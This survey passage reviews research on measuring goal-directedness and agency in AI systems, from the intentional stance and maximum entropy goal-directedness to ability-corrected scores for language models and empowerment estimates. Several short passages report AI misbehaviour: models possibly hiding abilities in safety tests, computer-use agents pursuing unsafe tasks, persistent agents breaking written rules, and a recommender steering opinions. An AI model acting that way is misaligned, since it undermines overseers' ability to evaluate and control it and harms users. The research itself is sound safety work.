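López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that their theory is "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". They conclude that a language model on its own lacks autonomy because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, sensors or standards of success. But they accept that it could be part of a larger agent, such as a robot that repaired its own sensors and rebuilt the structures it needed to keep running. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also mention robots as possible autonomous agents, and Bartlett and colleagues leave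 open the possibility of digital life.

The reply shows that the criterion doesn't exclude machines as such, but it leaves open how much a system must make for itself. A bacterium lives on sugar it didn't produce, so it is odd to count an external energy supply against a language model. A cochlear implant that a person relies on to hear traffic is a factory-made interpreter, so it lowers their SCI, but few people would say it makes them less of an agent.

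The criterion also differs from the distinction between tool AI and agent AI. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use it as an example of a device whose information matters for the patient's viability, not its own. Its SCI is zero because it makes none of its own parts. But it counts as an agent in the AI-safety sense, because it doses the patient without waiting for anyone to act on a reading.

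## Goal-directedness inferred from behaviour

An observer can predict what an artificial pancreas will do next by assuming that it is trying to keep the patient's blood sugar steady. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. An alternative is the physical stance, in which the observer predicts behaviour from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. On Dennett's view, people are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so predicts its behaviour best.

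Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, having a particular belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an outsider can make an educated guess about. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent. Researchers who turn the intentional stance into a formula mostly follow the second view. They define goal-directedness as how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, which differs from how much of its ability the system uses to pursue the goal.

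### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, choose between stances by calculating which gives the simpler description of what a system does. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, includes a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas its goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

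*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a different reason for separating thermostats from animals. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour, but the goal of getting food does. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the explanation.

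Orseau and colleagues start with two large sets of hypotheses. Each "device" hypothesis is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and each "agent" hypothesis is a goal that the system pursues with occasional mistakes. If an observer begins by thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses, on average, gave to the actions the system took, and M_d is the same for the device hypotheses.

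One test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device rule chose the triangle's next move using only its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion rules. Under an agent hypothesis, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability under the two kinds of hypothesis, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

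| Path | Device | Agent | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

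The first two paths follow simple reactive rules and don't lead efficiently to any balloon. The researchers hadn't included avoiding walls as a goal, though someone might attribute it to the second triangle. The path with a change of target counts as an agent's only because the researchers allowed goals to change occasionally. With a single fixed goal, its agent score would have been 92.1, and the device hypotheses would have scored better.

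Neither kind of hypothesis explains the random path. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than both, so the 92% means only that the device hypotheses did slightly less badly.

The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon shows that an inefficient system can still count as an agent. The odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to 1, compared with 940 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route. These odds measure an observer's confidence, which can grow with every step, so they don't show that the first triangle was more of an agent. A triangle that had a balloon as its goal but no idea how to get there would move much like the random one and probably count as a device.

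In the general version of the method, shorter descriptions start with a higher probability. But a device can be any computer program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes only a fixed number of extra bits for the planner, however complex the agent's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for computing time, but agents' planning would then go unpenalised, and almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a larger penalty for complicated goals. The result depends on how heavily the observer penalises planning.

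### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing, so they don't need a set of device hypotheses. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works as follows:

1. Choose which of the system's actions count as decisions, what it observes before each one, and a utility function, U, that says how good each outcome is.
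2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of imperfect maximisers of U, from hopeless to perfect, without further assumptions about how they behave.
3. Find the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

In symbols,

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(D) − log(1/n))]

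D is a decision with n options, and the sum runs over all decisions. E is the average over what the system does under its actual policy, π. The imperfect maximiser, π_β, gives each option a probability that depends on what the system has observed. For a single decision, this probability is proportional to e^(βU). When β is zero, the maximiser chooses at random, and as β grows, it picks the best option more reliably.

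Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options, with the same amount at stake each time, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The maximiser that predicts it best also picks the better option 90% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469 bits, while random guessing gives −1 bit. The system's MEG is the difference, 0.531 bits per choice, which is also the capacity of the two-button box that makes errors 10% of the time.

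| How often the system picks the better option | MEG per choice |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 80% | 0.278 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.531 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

A system that always picks the worse option scores as high as one that always picks the better option, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they regard the score as a measure of how unlikely it is that a system's results were an accident, and losing every time is as unlikely as winning every time. They add that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

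Equal stakes matter because an imperfect maximiser makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If half of the choices had three times the stakes of the others, a system that was right 90% of the time on both kinds would score only 0.45 bits per choice, because no single β would fit both.

The scores of separate decisions add up, so ten choices at 90% give 5.31 bits, more than a single perfect choice. A comparison between two systems is therefore hard to interpret unless they face the same task.

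### When nobody knows the goal

If the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every function in some class and keep the highest score. For example, a system might always choose the middle of three options worth 0, 1 and 2. Its average utility is the same as if it chose at random, so its MEG for that utility function is zero. But a utility function that favours the middle option predicts the system's choices perfectly and gives an MEG of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

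The class of utility functions can't include everything. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function can reward exactly the actions the system takes. MacDermott and colleagues say that people would therefore learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. They recommend using utility functions over outcomes instead.

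*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves more generally that if an observer can choose both a system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings, every system behaves optimally for some such pair, although the pair may be trivial. A system can also fit many pairs equally well. A goal that fits is therefore no evidence of agency unless the observer limited the choice of goals and beliefs beforehand.

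MEG is always zero for an outcome that a system can't affect. If no driver follows the route planner's advice, the planner can't be goal-directed towards the car's arrival. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, reach a different result because they look at whether a system's internal states change as an agent's beliefs would. A machine with no outputs can satisfy their definition, with "actions" that exist only in the observer's interpretation.

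MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can influence an outcome only through some intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. A researcher who suspects an AI of pursuing some outcome next year could therefore look for signs of goal-directedness towards variables measured tomorrow, provided that the AI can influence next year's outcome only through those variables.

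### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a grid four squares high and ten wide. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. Wind blows the agent an extra square towards the cliff 30% of the time. The agent receives +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, the agent followed a good policy but acted at random a fraction ε of the time. The researchers calculated MEG for both the true reward and the best utility function that a small neural network could find. The scores are totals for a whole run, in nats.

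| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random. The large gap in the first row means another utility function predicted the slightly careless agent far better than its actual reward did. The method is therefore better at detecting a pattern in behaviour than at identifying the goal behind it.

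In the second experiment, every policy was optimal and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG with unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With more than one goal square, the score for the true reward was 43% to 56% lower. More policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The unknown-utility score hardly changed, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well. With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score should have been at least 37.8, but it was lower because the search for the best utility function doesn't always find it.

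### How much of the score is skill

In the second experiment, MEG varied while performance stayed perfect because the task changed. Within one task, MEG for a known utility depends only on performance. In the equation that MacDermott and colleagues use to find the best β, the system's policy appears only through the average utility it earns, so two policies that earn the same average in the same task always have the same MEG. Among policies that do better than chance, the one with the higher average always has the higher MEG. Researchers therefore can't use this measure to find agents that perform equally well on the same task but differ in goal-directedness.

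MEG takes into account what a system can observe. Suppose a mouse's nose points to the correct side 80% of the time, and the mouse always follows it. The mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time and scores 1 bit, because a perfect maximiser with the same nose would do the same. A second mouse sees the cheese clearly but walks towards it only 80% of the time. It gets the cheese just as often but scores 0.278 bits.

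The formula makes no allowance for poor planning. Its maximisers know how good every option is and err only by choosing at random. A chess beginner may try hard to win but see only one move ahead. If the beginner picks the better of two moves 60% of the time, the score is 0.029 bits per choice, the same as for a grandmaster who is right only 60% of the time because of carelessness. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure each player's ability separately, as some studies have done with language models.

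Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where they had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls. A smaller share of its moves were optimal as the grids became larger and more maze-like. The goal was the same on every grid, so the decline was probably due to harder planning rather than weaker pursuit of the goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which doesn't change its difficulty, had no significant effect.

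In one version, the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The moves alone don't show whether the model had a second goal or had misunderstood the task, so Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to read the model's internal activity. These networks recovered a rough map of the grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some moves that looked aimless on the real grid could therefore have been sensible on the model's inaccurate map.

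Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to avoid relying on performance at one task. They compare three ways of generating a policy: choosing every action at random, finding a nearly optimal policy for a random reward function, and doing the same for a random sparse reward function. Sparse reward functions give rewards in only a few places, so a good policy has to look further ahead. Goal-directedness is the ratio of a policy's probability under one method to its probability under a less goal-directed one. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a policy came from a reward function rather than random actions, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

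In artificial worlds with ten states, the classifiers' most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state for ever. Policies made from rewards did this less often. The classifiers did less well in a taxi-driving game. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. They concluded that the classifiers might be detecting something simpler than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays put.

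They also fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B language model on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and others from one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activity ranked them correctly by how many tokens they had learned from, even for models that had learned from a different set of problems. But this is evidence about goal-directedness only if learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) challenges that assumption. Xu and Rivera also warn that such classifiers could instead measure how well a policy performs or how much training it has had.

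### Whether a system would adapt

These measures all depend on what a system does in the situations it actually meets. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method in *Agents and Devices* could mistake this rock for an agent because it considers only actual behaviour. They also point out that the method can't work when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, since no goal is simpler to describe than the choice itself.

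In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left with 10%. The mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. A researcher then makes the ice more slippery, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Trying to go left now gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch.

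A further experiment can distinguish the mouse's ends from its means. The researcher hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

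This test separates agency from performance at a single task. A policy that has finished training could fail the test even if it steers a car perfectly, while a mouse that needed hundreds of trials to switch direction would pass. The test is less independent of capability in Legg and Hutter's sense, because doing well across many environments usually requires adapting to them. It also requires some competence, since a mouse that never worked out how the ice affected its movement would fail however much it wanted cheese. To prove that their method identifies agents correctly, Kenton and colleagues had to assume that agents always choose optimally after a change.

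MacDermott and colleagues object that the test gives only a yes or no, and that the result depends on how a researcher draws the model. The test requires a distinction between ordinary events, such as where the cheese is today, and the rules behind them, such as how often the cheese is on the right. They show that the same mouse counts as an agent only if the researcher labels some variables as rules. They concede that MEG, unlike this test, covers only the situations a system usually encounters. Two almost identical policies can therefore have very different MEG scores if one different move at the start takes them to different places.

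The test can also reveal influence that a system's designers didn't intend. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content. An earlier proposal was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But developers usually build such models from past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the click data would change, and so would the user model and the program's policy. By this test, the program is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

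## Language models that do not fully use their abilities

Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't tell a careless grandmaster from a hard-working beginner, because it doesn't correct for ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this correction for language models in April 2025. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

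GD = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (max E[R(π_c)] − E[R(π₀)])

R is the return, the total reward from a task, and E is its average over many attempts. π is the model's actual policy, and π₀ is a policy that chooses at random. The letter c stands for the model's measured abilities, and the maximum is over all policies π_c with those abilities. GD is the share of the attainable improvement over chance that the model achieves. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

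Suppose two models each have five blocks, between 5 and 10 cm high, and have to build the tallest tower they can from two of them. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. The models and their results are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average height with random choices | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Average height with full use of its abilities | 16 cm | 17.5 cm |
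| Actual average height | 16 cm | 16.5 cm |
| GD | 1.0/1.0 = 1 | 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 |

Model B builds taller towers, but model A makes fuller use of its abilities. GD and performance can therefore rank models in opposite orders. This can happen only when the models' abilities differ, because between two models with the same abilities, the one that performs better always has the higher GD.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests that correcting for ability could in theory deal with odd cases, such as a stone that supposedly wants cheese but can't move. But the stone's actual, random and best possible returns are all the same, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the stone's score is undefined rather than low.

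### The block-stacking tasks

Judging whether a model fully uses its abilities requires estimating what it could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks because they could divide its tasks into parts and test each part separately. A model could reason in writing before each action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Each measurement had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. They told the model in its instructions that measurements were noisy and that it could take as many as it wanted.

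| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
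| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the program also replaced about a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to about a fifth of its own replies.

The researchers then simulated a model that used its abilities fully. For the two-block tower, the simulation worked as follows:

1. Take the blocks from one of the model's real attempts.
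2. For each block, pick one of the errors that the model made when estimating a height was its only task, and add it to the block's true height.
3. Stack the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the tower's true height.
4. Stack two random blocks for comparison.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results.

For the other tasks, the simulation also used the number of arrangements the model could list (there are 15 with five blocks), its errors in evaluating and choosing them, and how closely its finished towers matched its instructions.

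Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model attempted every task and subtask from 30 random starting points, or seeds, with three, four and five blocks. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

### Results from 2025

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers.

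Taking fewer measurements can be sensible. In another attempt, the same model measured the two blocks that looked tallest four times each and the other two only once each, and it built the tallest possible tower. But GD depends on the finished towers, not the number of measurements, and most models didn't reach the results their abilities allowed.

No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to full goal-directedness on it. They made mistakes when building was their only task, and built about as well when it was part of a larger one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built given arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so their goal-directedness was lower. As in the invented example, they had high ability but did not fully use it.

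Ranking the models by GD gave roughly the same order on all four tasks. This suggests that GD reflects something about the models and not just about one task, but the tasks share several subtasks and all take place in the same small world, so they aren't four independent tests. Everitt and colleagues also compared the order with results from a test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks fell down partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models with higher GD generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

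The researchers also changed the instructions for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the Information Gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what the simulation predicted if it fully used its abilities.

### Lack of effort or lack of ability

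The simulation assumes that a model shows its full ability when it does a subtask in isolation. In one such attempt, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings of a block 9.46 cm high, averaged them and answered 9.26 cm. It could have taken 30 readings without penalty, which would have reduced the typical error from about 0.55 cm to 0.17 cm. The simulation treats the errors from such short attempts as the best the model can do, so a model that makes little effort on every task could score 1.

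Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this subtask as a sign of goal-directedness, and find that it mostly agrees with GD. But if the number reflects how hard a model tries, the subtask can't measure ability alone. GD is better understood as comparing a model's behavior in a small task with its behavior in a large one.

The length of the conversation could also have affected the comparison, since language models often do worse with long texts. To check this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. But the researchers had also told the models what to do next, so the models may have done worse on the whole task because they couldn't organise the steps, not because they made less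 effort.

Everitt and colleagues reply that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the right general approach. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to hint that a first guess at an arrangement might not be the best. Later studies of other tasks have also found that a model can describe the right approach without being able to carry it out.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested six models in September 2026 on 354 mathematics problems that another model had divided into steps. Depending on the model, there were 33% to 48% of problems for which it could solve every tested step separately but never solved the whole problem in eight attempts, even when given a list of the steps and their answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps every time but failed all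 eight attempts at the whole problem, even when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in six attempts.

These shares are high partly because the researchers selected problems that a small model could solve in parts but not as a whole. They also left out the final step, which combines the results, because its answer would reveal the answer to the problem. A model that can't do that step will fail the problem even if it fully uses its abilities.

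Even clearer evidence comes from systems that cannot vary their effort. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (October 2026) studied systems that choose an agent's next action in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. Some of them could read every relevant fact from a record of events, and could choose perfectly when shown only the facts. When they had to do both at once, their accuracy was 20 to 45 percentage points lower. A simple program that combined their answers about the facts chose correctly at least 96% of the time. The GD formula would give these systems a low score, even though they can't decide to think for longer.

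The 2025 test also left little room to compare the best models. According to the forum post *GDM paper*, named after Google DeepMind, GPT-4 scored above 70% and Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95%, so later models could hardly have scored higher even if they used their abilities more fully. The post also says the method needs tasks whose results researchers can predict mathematically from the parts. It describes the measure as more useful for detecting when a model underperforms in a safety test, either because the testers have failed to bring out its abilities or because it is deliberately hiding them.

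### Later measurements and reasoning models

Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but left them out because the models often made up the environment's replies. This was a serious omission, because reasoning can reduce failures to combine skills. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (October 2025) looked at cases where a model could do each step of a task separately. GPT-4o failed to combine the steps in 49% of these cases, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. For DeepSeek's models, the failure rate was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it.

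*From Knowing to Acting* (June 2026) made a similar comparison, using tasks that a model can't do without an outside tool. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B often recognised that it needed a tool but didn't call one. This was 43 percentage points more common than calling a tool without having recognised the need. With reasoning, the difference was only 2 points, though both mismatches could still have been common.

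Li and colleagues' study of October 2026 included a recent reasoning model, GPT-6.1, which chose correctly in 88% of 19,663 situations. In 85% of its errors, it had answered every question about the facts correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model knows what to do and fails to do it, because GPT-6.1 read all the facts correctly in 94% of the situations, so most of its errors were bound to follow correct reading. Misreading the facts still mattered a great deal, since the model chose wrongly about 30% of the time after a mistake, compared with about 10% after reading everything correctly.

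In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) used a score that closely resembles GD. In July 2026, they had four models manage a simulated importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as port delays and failing suppliers, came and went. A model scored 0 if it did as well as a simple ordering rule that ignored all warning signs, and 1 if it did as well as a program that calculated the probability of each problem from the same information the models had. Because the top of the scale is an ideal reasoner's performance rather than the model's own ability, the score doesn't correct for capability as GD does.

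The four models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, noticed 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two with negative scores noticed problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem. Their records suggest that they scored poorly because they spent more on avoiding shortages than the shortages would have cost.

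The 2025 models fell short most clearly when gathering information, and reasoning models still had trouble with it in September 2026. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a reasoning model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or unusual its choices were. The correlations became positive when the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. This suggests that the model had lacked a way to tell which choices were worth exploring.

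### Looking at the model's map

A researcher can also look for the cause of an error inside the model, as Arghal and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-20B in a study that first appeared in February 2026. They warn that capability can confound any behavioural test of goal-directedness. They therefore trained small networks, called probes, to recover a map from the model's internal activity, and compared the model's moves with that map.

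The behavioural test used 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and from fully open to maze-like, with ten attempts at each. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes.

The best kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the map recovered by the probe. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been optimal on this map. They concluded that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

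The 58% is probably too high. Two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by chance. More of the model's moves were also optimal on the real grid (87%) than on the recovered map (83%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced the model's uncertainty about where the agent and the goal were to a single most likely position for each. In mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, the map accounted for only 37% of them. The others could reflect poor planning, weak pursuit of the goal or errors in the probe.

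It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found. When the researchers altered its internal activity to move the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

Arghal and colleagues also wanted to hide parts of the grid so that the model would have to explore. In this version, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether the models were unable to explore well or weren't pursuing the goal.

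*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) followed up by testing the same model on a grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is how much less value a move has than the best move, given those estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning, so a more accurate internal map does not explain the better moves.

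In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, which looks like a failure to use what it knew. The average gap is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from a poor estimate of what the model valued. On test positions that were held back, the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

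### Goals that the instructions leave out

GD covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block 30 times. A model that stops after three readings might be very effectively pursuing the goal of finishing promptly.

Models can also fail by pursuing the prompt's goal too hard. *Just Do It!?* (October 2025) measured "blind goal-directedness", the pursuit of a task even when it is unsafe or impossible, in models that operate a computer for a user. The models showed it in 81% of cases on average, and it didn't depend on their being able to finish the job. Llama-3.2-11B showed it in 89% of cases but carried out the undesirable action in only 18%. GPT-5 and three other strong models showed it in at least 84% and carried out the action in at least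 45%. Small models can therefore seem safer than they are because they lack the skill to do what they attempt.

Developers sometimes increase persistence on purpose so that models will complete long tasks. In November 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, using tasks that a model could finish only by breaking a written rule. Greater persistence raised the rate of violations from 29% to 58% across four models. The rate returned to roughly its earlier level only when a user asked for the reason behind each action before allowing the next. Under the GD formula, the extra violations would raise a model's goal-directedness score if the return rewards only finishing the task, but would lower it if the return also includes a large enough penalty for breaking rules.

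## Empowerment measured in language-model agents

Everitt and colleagues' score applies only to a goal that a researcher has named. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) tried to evaluate language models without naming a goal. They estimated how much the models' actions affected what happened next in text games, on copies of real websites and in simulated customer service. They hoped to use this estimate as a stand-in for capability where nobody has written a test, so they looked for agreement between the estimate and capability.

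### How skill enters the measure

Song and colleagues measured effective empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state under the policy the agent actually follows:

E(π) = average over s of I(A; S* | s)

Here s is a state the agent visits, A is the action it takes there, and S* is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. Empowerment was originally defined as a channel capacity, which uses the best possible choice of actions instead of the agent's own. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, explain that the capacity measures a state, while effective empowerment measures a set of policies.

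The term comes from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024). They wanted an AI assistant to increase a person's influence over events. The assistant could learn only from what the person did, not from what a more skilful person might have done.

Suppose an agent on a long line of cells moves left or right at each of ten steps. Half the time, someone asks it to end up ten cells to the left, and half the time ten cells to the right. The table compares the effective empowerment of three agents, calculated from the first move to the final position.

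| Agent | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes where it is asked | 3.46 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Moves at random | 3.46 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.1% |
| Always goes left | 3.46 bits | 0 bits | 50% |

All three agents have the same empowerment because they could reach the same 11 positions. Effective empowerment distinguishes the skilled agent from the random walker. The skilled agent's first move predicts where it will finish because its later moves continue in the same direction, while the random walker's later moves soon hide the effect of its first.

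But the agent that always goes left has less effective empowerment than the random walker, even though it fulfils far more requests. It would be perfect for someone who only wanted the left-hand cell, but its score would still be zero. Effective empowerment therefore depends on both how varied an agent's goals are and how skilfully it pursues them. In the games, Song and colleagues gave their agents randomly chosen goals but left those goals out of the data they used to estimate effective empowerment.

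### Estimating influence from text

On a line of cells, a researcher can count how often each move leads to each position. Counting fails on websites, where an agent may never see exactly the same text twice. Song and colleagues wrote a program, EELMA, that works from recordings of an agent's behaviour:

1. Take the text the agent observed, the action it chose, and the text it observed some steps later.
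2. Convert each of these into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. Train a scoring function to pick out the true later observation from a batch that includes observations from other runs, given the earlier observation and the action. This kind of training is called contrastive learning.
4. Train a second scoring function to do the same without the action.
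5. Subtract the second score from the first, and average the result over all the recorded steps.

After training, the first score is close to the logarithm of P(later | earlier, action)/P(later), and the second is close to the logarithm of P(later | earlier)/P(later). Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(later) and leaves the logarithm of how many times more likely the action made the later observation. If an action made a web page four times as likely to appear, that step counts as 2 bits in the average.

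Each score also contains an error that would disappear only with perfect training and an unlimited batch, so the difference can be too high or too low. Some published estimates are negative, even though true mutual information cannot be negative.

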